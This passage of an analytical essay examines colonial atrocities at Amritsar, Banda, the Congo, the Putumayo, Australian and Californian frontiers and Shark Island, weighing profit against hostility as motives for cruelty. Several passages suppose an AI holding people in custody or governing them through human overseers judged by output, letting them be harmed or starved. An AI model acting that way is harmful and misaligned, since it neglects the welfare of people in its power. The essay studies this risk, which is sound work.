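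At 12.40 Dyer learned that people planned to meet that afternoon in the Jallianwala Bagh, a piece of waste ground almost entirely enclosed by buildings. The British members estimated that between 10,000 and 20,000 people came. Many were villagers who had come to Amritsar for a religious festival. Dyer arrived with fifty riflemen, placed them on either side of the entrance and had them open fire within about thirty seconds, without warning the crowd. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes. People ran for the few exits, and Dyer directed the fire to wherever the crowd was thickest. He had also brought two armoured cars with machine guns, but the lane was too narrow for them. He told the committee that he would probably have used the guns if he could have got them in.

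The official count was 379 dead, of whom 87 came from outside the city, and perhaps three times as many wounded. The historian Kim Wagner puts the dead at 500 to 700, according to RealClearBooks' *Reviewing a Massacre* (2019).

### Punishment and "moral effect"

In a written report to his superiors in August 1919, Dyer said he had fired to produce "a sufficient moral effect" throughout the Punjab, no longer to disperse the crowd, and claimed he had fired no more than that required. Taken alone, this is deterrence, and a calm agent could have reasoned the same way. He was making an example of the people in the Bagh, so the number he was willing to kill depended on how frightened he wanted the rest of the province to be. But Dyer also wrote that with more troops he would have caused proportionately more casualties. If he really fired only as much as his purpose required, more rifles should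 have meant a shorter shooting with the same number of dead.

His spoken evidence sounds angrier. He said that the people in the Bagh were rebels and that he was "going to punish them". He conceded that he could quite possibly have dispersed them without firing, but said that then "they would all come back and laugh at me", and he would have made a fool of himself. Baumeister's theory that violence comes from threatened egotism fits this remark very well. The remark can also be read more coldly, since a few hundred soldiers can hold a large city only if its people believe they will shoot, which gives their officer a practical reason to mind being laughed at.

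Dyer's failure to warn the crowd makes it less likely that he fired only to secure obedience. An officer with that aim could have ordered the crowd to leave and fired if it refused. If it left, everyone in Amritsar would have seen that his orders worked. By firing at once, Dyer gave up the chance to find out whether these people were defying him, and many of them had never heard of his ban on gatherings. Deterrence depends on people believing that they will be safe if they obey, and the shooting at the Jallianwala Bagh gave them no reason to believe it.

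Dyer then marched his men away and made no arrangements for the wounded. He told the committee that this was "not my job", that the hospitals were open, and that the wounded stayed away from them for fear of arrest. Under his curfew, anyone on the streets after eight that evening also risked being shot. Leaving the wounded to bleed did nothing more to frighten the Punjab. Dyer seems not to have thought about them, rather than to have wanted to punish them further.

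Sir Michael O'Dwyer, who governed the Punjab, approved of the shooting the next day. He told the committee that "Amritsar city, as a whole, had committed murder and rebellion". By that reasoning, revenge for five deaths could extend to a crowd that had killed nobody. When the committee's members asked how he knew that the people in the Bagh sympathised with the murderers, he said he inferred it from the fact that they had met.

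The British members thought Dyer had honestly mistaken his duty. The Indian members called his method "inhuman and un-British" and thought it had turned people all over India against the government. In London, the India Office (1920) held that he had broken the rule that soldiers must use the minimum force necessary, and approved the decision not to employ him again in India.

### The crawling order

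The strongest evidence of a hostile motive in the whole affair is the crawling order, which Dyer gave six days after the shooting. He ordered Indians to go on all fours if they wanted to pass through the street where the mob had attacked Miss Sherwood, and he posted soldiers there to enforce this. Some people had to crawl to get to and from their own homes. The India Office found the order indefensible because it humiliated people who had nothing to do with the attack in order to impress the enormity of the crime on the rest of the city. Deterrence is a poor explanation for the order. The shooting might have been a brutal way to stop a rising, but by Dyer's own account Amritsar became normal "very shortly" after 13 April, so there was no rising to stop by the time he gave the crawling order.

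Other officers did similar things. In Lahore, Lieutenant-Colonel Frank Johnson made students from three colleges report for roll-call four times a day for nearly three weeks. When a committee member suggested that some had walked 17 miles a day in the May heat, Johnson replied that it was 16 and that he had measured it on the map. After somebody tore a martial-law notice off the wall of another college, he locked its professors and 65 students in a fort for about thirty hours. He agreed that he had been longing for an opportunity to show people the power of martial law. The India Office concluded that officers had too often given orders "calculated, if not intended, to humiliate Indians as a race".

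Johnson's students came to much less harm than the people in the Bagh. Johnson claimed that he had wanted his opportunity only for the people's own good, and said he would do the same again. Humiliation of this kind would be the harm most likely to disappear under an agent that had no interest in status or submission for their own sake.

### Fear and the memory of 1857

Wagner attributes the massacre to fear. In 1857 Indian soldiers had mutinied, much of northern India had joined them, and the British had put down the rising with mass executions. Pillai, in *The ghosts of Amritsar*, quotes Wagner as saying that "in the British colonial imagination, the 'Mutiny' never ended". An official who thought this way could take any large gathering for the start of another rising. In the earlier inequality, this memory kept *p*, his estimate of the danger, far too high. Even the committee's British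 members, who defended most of what the authorities did, found no proof that anyone had conspired before the riots to overthrow British rule.

The memory of 1857 also included a way to respond to revolt. Pillai describes how the British executed rebels by tying them to the mouths of cannon, a method that somebody still recommended in the 1870s as merciful and well suited to terrifying bystanders. Dyer defended the shooting to the committee in nearly the same way, calling it "a merciful act though a horrible act" because he believed it had saved lives. Wagner treats the massacre as a "calculated move to strike terror" and denies that it was the isolated product of a brutal mind, according to Queen Mary University of London's *One hundred years on from the massacre at Amritsar*. But The Tribune also quotes him calling the shooting "an end in itself". These claims are hard to reconcile, unless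 he means that officials had got so used to displays of force that they no longer asked whether each one was needed.

Wagner's critics say he makes the British too much alike. The reviewer in Outlook India's *Myth Under A Microscope* complains that he neglects both the officials trying to bring in self-government and the widespread British revulsion at the massacre, for which his own book gives plenty of evidence. The revulsion was real but limited. 1914-1918-online's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre* notes that the aerial bombing of Gujranwala and the public floggings in Amritsar drew much less condemnation, and that the British press raised money for Dyer.

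The committee's account of 10 April gives a more direct reason for doubt. Miles Irving, the deputy commissioner, had been so worried about Amritsar that he asked for more troops. On a bridge that day, as a crowd closed in on his men, he hesitated to let them fire because he was afraid of hitting two Indians at the front who were trying to turn it back. He gave the order only when the crowd rushed forward throwing stones. Dyer's crowd was sitting on the ground listening to a speech. The comparison isn't perfect, because Dyer knew about the five murders and Irving did not yet. But Irving had inherited the same memory of 1857 and was in more immediate danger, so the memory alone can't explain why Dyer gave no warning.

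Wagner also doubts that Dyer planned the massacre. According to RealClearBooks, he argues that Dyer did not know the city or the layout of the Bagh and may have taken the meeting as a direct challenge. Dyer, however, told the committee that he had made up his mind on the way there. He had reasons to say this even if it was untrue, since his superiors had congratulated him on a decisive act and an officer who had panicked would hardly have wanted to admit it. His testimony may make the shooting look more calculated than it was.

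The committee heard very little from the people he had shot at. The Indian National Congress refused to give evidence in Lahore because the Punjab government would not let its imprisoned leaders out for the inquiry. After the leaders were released at the end of December, Congress offered to bring its witnesses, but Hunter refused to reopen the hearings. The government of India later said that more evidence about the shooting would have added nothing. The British members wrote that nobody had proved to them that the wounded suffered unnecessarily for lack of treatment, but they had heard from so few of the wounded or their families that such proof was unlikely.

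### Nutmeg in the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company wanted to be the only buyer of nutmeg and mace, which in the early seventeenth century came only from the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. From 1602 it persuaded some of the islands' leading men to promise to sell to nobody else. But the islanders grew too little food to live on and depended on Javanese and other merchants who traded rice for spices, so they kept selling to them. In 1609 Admiral Pieter Verhoeff landed to build a fort. The islanders invited him to a negotiation and killed him and a party of his men there. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, then a junior merchant, had come with Verhoeff's fleet.

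Coen returned in 1621 as governor-general with a fleet and well over a thousand soldiers, who conquered the largest island and burned villages. The Dutch tortured captive leaders until some confessed to a plot, and Japanese mercenaries working for the company then beheaded 44 of the leaders. Historians usually estimate that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the invasion and about 1,000 afterwards, though nobody had taken a census. The rest died in the fighting, starved in the hills, fled to other islands or were taken to Batavia (now Jakarta) as slaves. The company divided the nutmeg groves into plantations and brought in enslaved people from elsewhere to work them.

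Revenge for 1609 probably played some part. Coen had known the men who died, and the Dutch treated the killings as treachery that entitled them to make war. The executions look like retaliation. But twelve years had passed, and the company's directors in Amsterdam, who had lost only employees, had proposed getting rid of the leaders and settling other people on the islands. Revenge also does not explain why the company wanted plantations. Coen needed growers who could not sell to anyone else, and he got them by replacing free people with slaves.

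Laurens Reael, an earlier governor-general, also wanted the nutmeg and knew as well as Coen what had happened to Verhoeff, but he objected to using force to cut the islanders off from the merchants who fed them. Profit could be pursued through a milder policy, though Reael's had not produced a monopoly and Coen's did. When the directors heard how Coen had done it, they wished he had been more moderate, but they kept the islands.

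The islanders were in a very weak position because the company hardly needed them. The trees would bear nutmeg for whoever tended them. But the new planters turned out not to know how to tend them, so the company sent some of the captives back from Batavia to help, because it could not yet get their skill from anyone else.

### Quotas, hostages and cartridges in the Congo

The rubber companies of the Congo had a better reason to keep people alive, because they needed villagers to find and tap the wild vines. King Leopold II of Belgium had obtained the Congo Free State as his personal colony in 1885. In return, according to VoxEU, he promised to end the slave trade and keep the country open to free trade. He then claimed most of the land and its rubber for his state and let private companies exploit large parts of it. Historians dispute how much his character mattered, but he never visited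 the Congo, and he was interested in its inhabitants mostly for what they could be made to collect.

Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled up the Congo in 1903 and described the rubber system in a report that the British government published in February 1904. Villages owed a fixed amount of rubber every week or two. The Europeans who ran the collecting posts earned bonuses on the rubber collected, and they put armed African guards in the villages to enforce the quotas. When a village fell short, the guards seized people, often women, and held them until the men brought the rubber. They flogged or shot people who failed repeatedly or ran away. Collectors used up the nearest vines, so they had to go further into the forest each time. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero, 2016) describes how people struggled to fill their quotas as rubber grew scarcer, and how the companies co-opted local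 chiefs into supporting the system.

The severed hands for which the Congo became notorious came partly from a rule about ammunition. European officers suspected soldiers of wasting cartridges on hunting, so they required each soldier to return every unused cartridge and to bring back a human right hand for each one he had fired. A soldier who had missed, or who had shot an animal for food, could make up the number by cutting a hand off someone living. Casement passed on one informant's claim that state troops on a single river had used 6,000 cartridges in six months. The informant concluded that they had killed or mutilated at least 6,000 people, which doesn't follow, because some of those cartridges must have been used on game or on shots that missed. But an officer could enforce the rule without hating anybody, because he was trying to account for his ammunition.

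Leopold answered the outcry over Casement's report by sending out three jurists, a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss, as a commission of inquiry. From October 1904 until early 1905, they heard evidence in the Congo from many Africans as well as missionaries and officials. One chief is said to have laid 110 twigs on the table, one for each of his people the guards had killed. Although the king had appointed them, the commissioners confirmed the hostage-taking, the floggings and the killings by guards. They also accepted that soldiers had cut off hands, but did not find that Europeans had done so themselves. The government published the commission's report but withheld the witnesses' statements, which stayed in the archives for decades.

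One of Casement's cases shows how uncertain such testimony could be. A boy named Epondo told him that a company guard had cut off his hand. Epondo later told officials that a wild boar had bitten it, and the commission believed the second story. That story may have been true, or Epondo may have told it out of fear. Defenders of the state emphasized the case, but the commission found enough other evidence to condemn the system without it.

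In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) tried to measure how long the damage lasted by comparing people on either side of the borders of former rubber concessions in the north of the colony. Their method, regression discontinuity, assumes that places just inside a border are much like places just outside it, apart from the concession. According to Lowes and Montero, the borders were arbitrarily defined, so a sudden difference at the line is probably due to what happened inside. More than a century after the rubber boom, people inside had significantly worse education, wealth and health than people outside. Surveys and experiments near one of the borders suggested that village chiefs were part of the reason. Chiefs inside the old concession provided fewer public goods, and they were less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited their position.

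The study also found that people inside were more trusting, more cohesive and more supportive of sharing income. The companies may have driven people to rely on one another, but the comparison cannot establish this. It also understates the total harm, because the people just outside the border had lived under Leopold's state too. It does show that a system set up for revenue could go on harming people long after anyone was collecting the revenue, so the concessions did very badly on the third measure of a custodian's cruelty, whether the suffering ends.

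### Torture on the Putumayo

In 1910 Casement investigated a second rubber company, the Peruvian Amazon Company, which operated along the Putumayo river in territory that Peru and Colombia both claimed. Julio César Arana, a Peruvian trader, ran the company, which had a board of directors in London. The company divided the forest into sections, and for years the chief of each section had earned no salary, only a commission on the rubber he delivered. The chiefs' men hunted down the Huitoto, Bora and other peoples of the region, made them bring in rubber and flogged those whose loads were too light. Casement reported that a large majority of the people he saw had scars from flogging.

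So far this is much like the Congo, but the section chiefs went well beyond flogging people for rubber. Witnesses told Casement that chiefs had starved prisoners to death in stocks, held people under water until they nearly drowned, and burned others alive. Some said that overseers had killed for amusement. Casement's main witnesses were thirty men from Barbados the company had hired as overseers. He could question them because they were British subjects. Many confessed to their own crimes, which makes them easier to believe, though they also had a motive to say they had acted under orders. Some had in fact been put in the stocks themselves after disobeying a chief. Casement could speak to the victims only through interpreters, and his report gives very little space to their accounts.

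Payment by commission can explain some of this violence but surely not all of it. People whom a chief burned alive brought in no more rubber. Their deaths might have terrified others into working harder, but a quicker killing would have been just as frightening. In a 1984 essay on Casement's report, the anthropologist Michael Taussig argued that looking for an economic purpose misses what was going on, since labour was scarce and the chiefs were destroying it. He thought the chiefs told one another stories about cannibals and imminent Indian risings until torture came to seem both necessary and normal. In his view, they were imitating the savagery they had imagined in their victims.

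Contemporary evidence supports the part of Taussig's account about fear. Rómulo Paredes, a Peruvian judge who investigated in 1911, described section chiefs who saw conspiracies and attacks everywhere and killed because of them. This fear might also have an economic explanation, since the chiefs were few, had treated people appallingly, and could expect to be killed if they lost control. Taussig's account better explains the elaborate tortures, but it doesn't explain why they happened there and not at every lonely trading post where people told frightening stories. The company had given armed men a reward for rubber and complete power over the people who gathered it, and nobody stopped them. Some did only what brought in rubber, while others found they could also commit cruelties that had nothing to do with it.

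The directors in London said they had known nothing about it. A House of Commons committee that examined them in 1912 and 1913 blamed them for not finding out. They appear to have had no particular feeling about the Huitoto, and for several years they had received the accounts without asking how the company got the rubber.

### Agents and targets

In the Congo and on the Putumayo, agents sometimes killed the people on whom the owners' income depended. This makes more sense when the interests of the owner and the agent are considered separately. Suppose that flogging a man gets an extra *r* kilos of rubber out of him this season but has a chance *d* of killing him, and that he would otherwise have brought in another *V* kilos over the rest of his life. The owner loses on average whenever *d* × *V* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 20, *d* is one in ten and *V* is 500, the owner gives up an expected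 50 kilos to gain 20. But a section chief who lives on his commission and plans to leave in a year counts only the 20 kilos gained.

An owner without any pity could still forbid such a flogging out of self-interest, but only if he knew about it and expected the man to be useful for a long time. The owners knew mainly the weight of the rubber. As the vines ran out, *V* fell, and the owner had less reason to protect anyone. In Banda, *V* was close to zero from the start for most of the islanders, because the company could get its nutmeg without them.

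This arrangement produces two kinds of cruelty, only one of which depends on hostile motives. Hostage-taking, flogging and the counting of hands were ways to force people to work and to monitor the soldiers who drove them. An agent without malice could adopt all of them if it wanted the rubber and did not care what happened to the people. The burnings and the killings for amusement came from the desires and fears of the men on the spot.

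An AI that controlled people's lives might avoid the second kind if it did its own work or used machines like itself. It might also see at once that a supervisor was destroying workers it needed, which the directors in London did not. But if it governed through human overseers and judged them by output, it would bring back their grudges and appetites, and it would have no reason to restrain them as long as output didn't fall.

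In these four cases, violence for profit was no milder than violence meant to punish. Dyer killed hundreds of people in ten minutes. The Dutch company emptied the Banda Islands of most of their people, and the rubber regimes went on for years and killed many times more than he did. These cases don't show how violent commercial regimes were in general, because the ones here are among the worst on record and historians study them for that reason. Many other companies cheated and overworked people without exterminating them. The companies here also had years in which to do harm, while Dyer had a few weeks of martial law.

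## Massacre registers: recorded motives in Australia and California

A massacre register gives a less selective picture than a few notorious cases like Amritsar and the Congo. Its compilers search the records of a whole frontier, list every mass killing they can find evidence for, and record the same details for each, such as the date, the attackers, the number of dead and the apparent reason.

### How the Australian register works

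The historian Lyndall Ryan and her colleagues mapped massacres on the Australian frontier from 1788, when British colonisation began, to 1930. The University of Newcastle's *Introduction* to the map defines a frontier massacre as "the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation". The team chose six because Aboriginal people often lived in groups of about twenty. Losing six people at once reduced such a group by 30 per cent and left the survivors less able to hunt, raise children or withstand another attack.

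This definition leaves out many killings, since colonists shooting five people at a waterhole would not count as a massacre. The Conversation's *Noted works* reports an estimate by the historian Nicholas Clements that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone during Tasmania's Black War of the 1820s. The University of Newcastle's *Statistics*, from a slightly earlier edition of the register, counts 478 Aboriginal people killed in all of Tasmania's recorded massacres.

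The researchers used more than 90 newspapers, as well as police and government reports, settlers' diaries, missionaries' letters and interviews with Aboriginal people and colonists. Attackers usually agreed to keep quiet, so the most reliable accounts often date from long afterwards, when nobody feared arrest any more. The team gave each massacre one to three stars. One star means there is reliable evidence that the massacre happened but more corroboration is needed, and three stars mean there is detailed evidence from several reliable sources. If the sources gave a range of six to ten deaths, the team recorded six.

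The final edition, of November 2024, lists 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths, the great majority of them Aboriginal people killed by colonists. It has more sites than the 2022 edition but about 600 fewer deaths, because the team lowered some very large tolls that came only from late and poorly corroborated accounts.

Half of the massacres happened after October 1861, according to TLCMap's *Basic Statistics*, and the last was in 1928. From 1860 on, the average number of Aboriginal dead in a massacre rose from 21 to 27. The rise may reflect better weapons as well as, or instead of, growing hatred. Soldiers had to stand up to load a musket, which had a range of about 80 yards, whereas the rifles that became common after 1860 had a range of about 300.

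### What the motive codes record

The researchers recorded the motive as either "reprisal" or "opportunity". A reprisal was a response to a specific incident, such as the alleged killing of a colonist, the theft of livestock or the burning of a hut. Opportunity covered everything else, including clearing people off land before setting up a sheep or cattle station, keeping them away from water, and shooting people met by chance.

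These codes record what set off a massacre, which is not quite the same as a motive. A stockman enraged by a friend's murder and an officer who calmly wanted to frighten the neighbouring peoples would both be coded as acting in reprisal. "Opportunity" covers both a man who hated Aboriginal people and one who just wanted their waterhole.

The university's statistics break the massacres down by decade, state and type of attacker, but not by motive. The earliest entries give some idea of the mix. Ryan, Debenham and colleagues (2024), in *Chronological List Of Known Colonial Frontier Massacre Sites*, begin with these nine:

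| Place and date | Recorded dead | Code | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkesbury, 1794 | 7 | Reprisal | An attack on a settler and his servant, then a robbery |
| Hawkesbury, 1795 | 7 | Reprisal | The alleged killing of two settlers |
| Risdon Cove, 1804 | 30 | Opportunity | A kangaroo hunt came near a new British outpost |
| Yarramundi, 1805 | 7 | Reprisal | Killings on outlying farms |
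| Twofold Bay, 1806 | 9 | Opportunity | Sealers abducted at least one woman, and men came to get her back |
| Scantlands Plains, 1815 | 17 | Reprisal | The killing of several hundred sheep |
| Appin, 1816 | 14 | Opportunity | Soldiers came upon a camp at night |
| Minnamurra River, 1818 | 6 | Opportunity | No incident recorded |
| Eight Mile Swamp Creek, 1823–24 | 6 | Reprisal | The killing of seven workers |

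Five of the nine massacres were reprisals, which killed 44 people, and four were "opportunity" massacres, which killed 59. Three of the reprisals followed killings of colonists and together killed 20 Aboriginal people. The single reprisal for sheep killed 17, which shows that dead animals could be enough to provoke a massacre. Nine early massacres can't represent all 438, and half of the "opportunity" deaths come from Risdon Cove alone, where witnesses' estimates of the dead ranged from two to fifty.

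The two codes, reprisal and opportunity, leave out much about motive. In 1795 the soldiers on the Hawkesbury had orders to "drive the natives to a distance" and to hang the bodies of anyone they killed from gibbets, in the hope of striking terror. This reprisal was also meant to deter people and clear them from the area. The sealers at Twofold Bay claimed to be retaliating for an attack, although they had started the quarrel by taking a woman, and the researchers coded the killings as opportunity. They coded the Appin massacre the same way, even though Governor Lachlan Macquarie had sent the soldiers on a punitive expedition.

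The evidence from Risdon Cove could support several motives. The magistrate who led the final charge claimed that 600 warriors had threatened the outpost, which would make fear the motive. A convict who said he had seen the massacre testified that the Aboriginal people hadn't known there were white men in the country. In the 1850s, the senior officer's former commander told the historian James Bonwick that the officer had been drunk and that the firing came from a "brutal desire" to see people run. If that is true, the motive comes close to sadism, but Bonwick heard the story second-hand, about half a century after the event.

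In the Newcastle Herald's *Newcastle professor's massacre map plots more of Australia's untold history*, Ryan says most massacres were planned and were "not a sudden rush of blood to the head". She describes attackers who made sure their rifles were loaded and usually struck around dawn. Such planning is evidence against panic and sudden rage, but not against revenge, which people can plan for weeks.

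### How many deaths for one

Ideally, we would divide the number of Aboriginal people killed by the number of colonists whose deaths the attackers were avenging. The register has a field for those deaths, but it contains a number for some massacres, a list of names for others, and the word "sheep" for Scantlands Plains, so we can't simply add up the entries. For two of the nine early massacres, the field specifies dead colonists. In those two, attackers killed 13 Aboriginal people in return for nine colonists, or about 1.4 for each.

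Other reprisals were far more lopsided. In 1928 Aboriginal men killed a dingo trapper near Coniston station in the Northern Territory. A police constable and his companions then shot 31 people by the official count, though historians think the real number was much higher.

Any ratio of reprisal killings to colonist deaths calculated from the register will also be distorted. The register omits reprisals that killed fewer than six people, which makes reprisals look more lopsided than they were. Counting each site separately makes them look less lopsided, because one colonist's death could lead to several massacres. If a party avenged one man by killing ten people at each of three camps, the ratio at each site would be ten to one, but the true ratio would be thirty to one. The final edition includes at least 23 groups of connected massacres, covering at least 66 incidents.

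A high ratio doesn't directly measure hatred, either. Someone who wants a life for a life has a reason to stop at one. An attacker who kills thirty may want to frighten the survivors or empty the whole district, or may think so little of Aboriginal people that thirty deaths don't seem like many. The University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022) describes 19 "genocidal massacres", in which the same attackers killed people over weeks or months in reprisal for the death of a colonist, with the aim of killing every Aboriginal person in the region. The colonist's death explains when these attacks began better than it explains why they continued.

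### Whose word "reprisal" is

The main difficulty with the reprisal code is that the killers often supplied the reason themselves. They had a legal motive to claim reprisal, because colonial law in principle protected Aboriginal people from murder. After the killings at Eight Mile Swamp Creek, five men stood trial for manslaughter over the deaths of three women. A magistrate, William Cox, told the court that Aboriginal people "may now be called at war with the Europeans" and that the killing was therefore justifiable. The jury found too little evidence to convict. The inquiry into Coniston also found the shootings justified.

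Even when the provocation was real, it was rarely the start of the dispute. Settlers' sheep and cattle destroyed the plants and drove away the animals that Aboriginal people ate. Hungry people then killed livestock, and settlers rode out to punish them. The resulting massacre counts as a reprisal, but settlers had started the dispute by occupying the land.

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settler colonialism eliminates indigenous people because it needs their land, whatever the settlers feel about them. In *The Settler Complex* (2013), he remarked that settlers talk a lot about hard work and sacrifice, and that they always imply a right to the land. In his view, the "logic of elimination" continued after the shooting stopped, in the removal of Aboriginal children from their families and in the policy of assimilation, by which governments tried to make Aboriginal people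 disappear into the white population.

Other historians give more weight to what the killers felt. Barry Morris argued that mass killings were often vengeful and had no direct connection with expansion, according to van der Walle's *The Settler and the Land* (2018). His main example is Myall Creek in New South Wales, where stockmen killed 28 Aboriginal people in 1838 without any immediate contest over land. The courts convicted and hanged seven of the killers, the only time this happened after a frontier massacre. Right Now's *Reconciliation in Tasmania* similarly claims that only a few colonists in the Black War killed out of racism or greed, and that most acted mainly from fear and revenge.

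Changes in the need for labour can help test these views. In south-eastern Australia, settlers' interests changed while their feelings probably stayed much the same, whereas Leutwein and Trotha served the same colony but differed in feeling. Britain had supplied the early colony with convict workers, so settlers had little use for Aboriginal labour. When the gold rush of the 1850s drew white workers away, sheep farmers had to hire Aboriginal people, and van der Walle reports that the killing declined. The earlier edition of the register supports this. It lists 25 massacres in New South Wales in the 1840s and six in the 1850s, and in Victoria the number fell from 34 to four.

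The decline has another explanation that also fits Wolfe's theory, so it is weaker evidence for material interest than it looks. By the 1850s settlers had taken most of the good grazing land in the south-east, and many of the people who might have resisted were dead. In Queensland, where settlers were still taking land, recorded massacres rose from 15 in the 1850s to 33 in the 1860s. I would not infer from the southern figures alone that settlers stopped killing Aboriginal people because they now found them useful.

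Wolfe and his critics are partly answering different questions. Land explains why massacres spread across the continent with the frontier. Fear and vengeance may explain why a party attacked a certain camp in a certain week, and perhaps why it killed thirty people rather than three. Wolfe's theory is less useful for explaining the number of dead, because he counts both massacre and assimilation as elimination, even though children whom officials took from their families were not killed. If an agent without anger took the land people lived on, they would still kill its sheep, and it would still have a reason to stop them.

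### Revenge and convenience in California

The United States took California from Mexico in 1846, and the gold rush brought hundreds of thousands of newcomers. Benjamin Madley, a historian at UCLA, has compiled a record of the killing of Native Californians from 1846 to 1873. Some of the killing was plainly revenge. In a lecture summarised in the USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, he described how vigilantes and soldiers responded to the killing of two white ranchers by killing 1,000 or more Native people between December 1849 and May 1850. The vigilantes began with farm and ranch workers in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. Those workers were useful to other settlers, so it is hard to see what material interest their deaths served.

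Other killings seem to have been more a matter of convenience. Madley, in *The Savages Were in the Way*, quotes the demographer Sherburne Cook, who wrote in 1943 that killing Native people was the "quickest and easiest way" to get rid of them. In the earlier inequality, *c* was low. State legislators also raised up to $1.51 million for militia expeditions, and Congress later repaid much of the cost, so the volunteers and their neighbours didn't have to pay for all of it.

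Madley calls the result genocide, which under the United Nations convention requires an intent to destroy a group. He points out that people can have that intent for territorial or economic reasons, without racial hatred. California's first elected governor declared in 1851 that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians were extinct. His declaration is good evidence of what he expected and was willing to support, but it does not establish his motive.

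### How much of the population loss was killing

Madley told Karlin, in *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native Californians between 1846 and 1873. Over roughly the same period, the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000, a loss of 120,000. The share due to direct killing is therefore:

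- Low estimate: 9,492 ÷ 120,000 = 7.9 per cent
- High estimate: 16,094 ÷ 120,000 = 13.4 per cent

Cook's count of 4,556 violent deaths between 1847 and 1865 would give less than 4 per cent. Madley thinks the true number was probably well above his own range, but even twice his high estimate would be only 27 per cent.

The calculation is rough because, leaving migration aside, the fall in population equals deaths minus births, not deaths alone. If 30,000 children were born in those years, for example, 150,000 people must have died, and direct killing would account for between 6 and 11 per cent of the deaths. A drop in births also made the fall larger without adding to the number of deaths.

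Most of the others died of disease, hunger and exposure, or under forced labour and confinement. The violence indirectly caused some of these deaths. Attackers destroyed villages and food stores and drove the survivors into deserts and mountains. Hunger weakened people's resistance to disease and caused more miscarriages and stillbirths. Raiders took at least 3,000 to 4,000 children, which broke up families that might have had more children.

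Let *k* be the share of the loss due to direct killing, and *f* the fraction of the remaining loss that would not have happened without the violence. The violence then accounts for *k* + *f*(1 − *k*) of the total. If *k* is 10 per cent, this share is 28 per cent when *f* is one fifth and 55 per cent when *f* is one half. Nobody knows *f*, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that the share depends heavily on indirect deaths. Some of those deaths would still have happened without hatred, since someone who only wanted the land could also burn a village's food to make people leave.

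Even without a campaign of extermination, California's Native population fell from perhaps 310,000 to 150,000 under Spanish, Russian and Mexican colonisation between 1769 and 1846. Franciscan missionaries wanted living converts, but some 62,600 of the deaths occurred at or near their missions. The population fell by a little under 1 per cent a year in that period and by more than 6 per cent a year under the United States. The missions reached only part of California, so colonists' treatment of the people they controlled doesn't fully explain the difference.

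Native people who survived the attacks were not necessarily safe on the reservations. At Round Valley in northern California, officials expected workers to live on 480 to 910 calories a day, and the ration later fell to between 160 and 390. The reservations had hundreds of cattle, but officials did not let Native people eat them. Nobody can do farm work for long on so little food, so the officials either expected to replace the workers or did not much care whether they lived.

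## Camps and famines: deaths in a government's keeping

By the time officials cut the rations at Round Valley, the people there had stopped fighting and had no other source of food. People in AI custody would be in much the same position. Colonial governments elsewhere put far more people in that position. The German army in South West Africa and the British army in South Africa held civilians in camps, and tens of millions of Indians came to depend on British officials when they could no longer grow or buy enough food. Most of those who died were killed by hunger, cold or disease while soldiers or officials decided what they ate and often where they slept.

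### Forced labour and Shark Island

The chancellor ordered the camps in December 1904 to house and maintain the surviving Herero, but the army also put the prisoners to work. Men, women and children built railways and harbours, and private employers could get prisoners too. According to *From Windhoek to Auschwitz?* (Zimmerer, 2024), the army counted 7,682 deaths between October 1904 and March 1907, or 30 to 50 per cent of everyone it had held. The range is wide because nobody knows how many people passed through the camps, and it implies a total of between 15,000 and 26,000 prisoners.

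Prisoners on the southern railway, which started at the port of Lüderitz, fared worse. Between January 1906 and June 1907 the builders used 2,014 prisoners, of whom 1,359 (67 per cent) died. The colony badly needed the line, but the builders seem to have had little reason to keep their workers alive, because they had not had to recruit them and the army kept sending more. A section chief on the Putumayo was in much the same position, since he was concerned with the current season's rubber and not with how long the workers would live.

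The worst camp was on Shark Island, a strip of bare, windy rock in Lüderitz harbour. The first Herero prisoners arrived early in 1905, and 191 of them, including 73 children, had died by the end of May. August Kuhlmann, a missionary who visited that July, found 487 Herero living in the open or under sacks propped against the rocks, with one blanket each. Smallpox patients lay on a separate rock, where waves broke around them at high tide. Kuhlmann reported that the overseer gave heavier work to girls who refused to have sex with him. He also heard that the authorities in Swakopmund, further up the coast, had been sending their weakest prisoners to Shark Island.

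About 1,700 Nama followed in September 1906. They had surrendered on the understanding that they could settle in their own district, around Gibeon. The army sent them to Windhoek, then moved them to the island after several ran away. Their rations were mostly rice, white flour and pulses, with very little to cook them on, and many developed scurvy. When a missionary advised Samuel Isaak, one of their leaders, to look for shellfish, Isaak told him that people had already eaten them all.

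In March 1907 officials counted 1,203 Nama dead and 573 survivors, 1,776 in all, although they had sent more than 2,000 to the island. *The angel of death has descended violently among them* (Erichsen, 2005) puts the deaths at about 1,550, a figure that includes 123 sick people whom officials expected to die soon. Estorff, the officer who had argued with Trotha in the Omaheke, later put the number at more than 1,900. The Mail & Guardian says that as many as 80 per cent of the prisoners sent to the island never left it. On any of these figures, more than half of the Nama sent to the island died there, most of them within seven months.

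The camp's doctor, Hugo Bofinger, blamed the prisoners' lack of hygiene, and some later writers have noted that German soldiers were dying of typhoid as well. Erichsen tested this by comparing the prisoners with the white residents of Lüderitz. The whites were mostly grown men who had not just come through a war as fugitives, so one wouldn't expect equal rates. But 66 of the town's roughly 1,000 whites (about 7 per cent) died in the whole of 1906, 31 of them from typhoid, while 656 of some 2,000 Nama on the island (33 per cent) died between mid-September and the end of December.

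The district commissioner knew how to fight an epidemic. In February 1907 he ordered residents to keep the streets clean and to give their African servants shelter and toilets, but his order did not mention the camps.

### Murder or neglect?

Zimmerer thinks the army murdered these prisoners through deliberate neglect. He points out that clerks used death certificates with "death by enfeeblement" already filled in, and that nobody fed the prisoners better even when their labour was needed. Almost 500 Nama men had begun blasting rock for a new quay on the island. By Christmas only 30 or 40 were fit to work, and in January the authorities gave up the project. According to a missionary, Emil Laaf, the commander in the south, Berthold von Deimling, refused to move the camp to the mainland and said that no Nama would leave the island alive as long as he was in charge. The remark is secondhand,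 but the camp did stay on the island until Deimling had gone.

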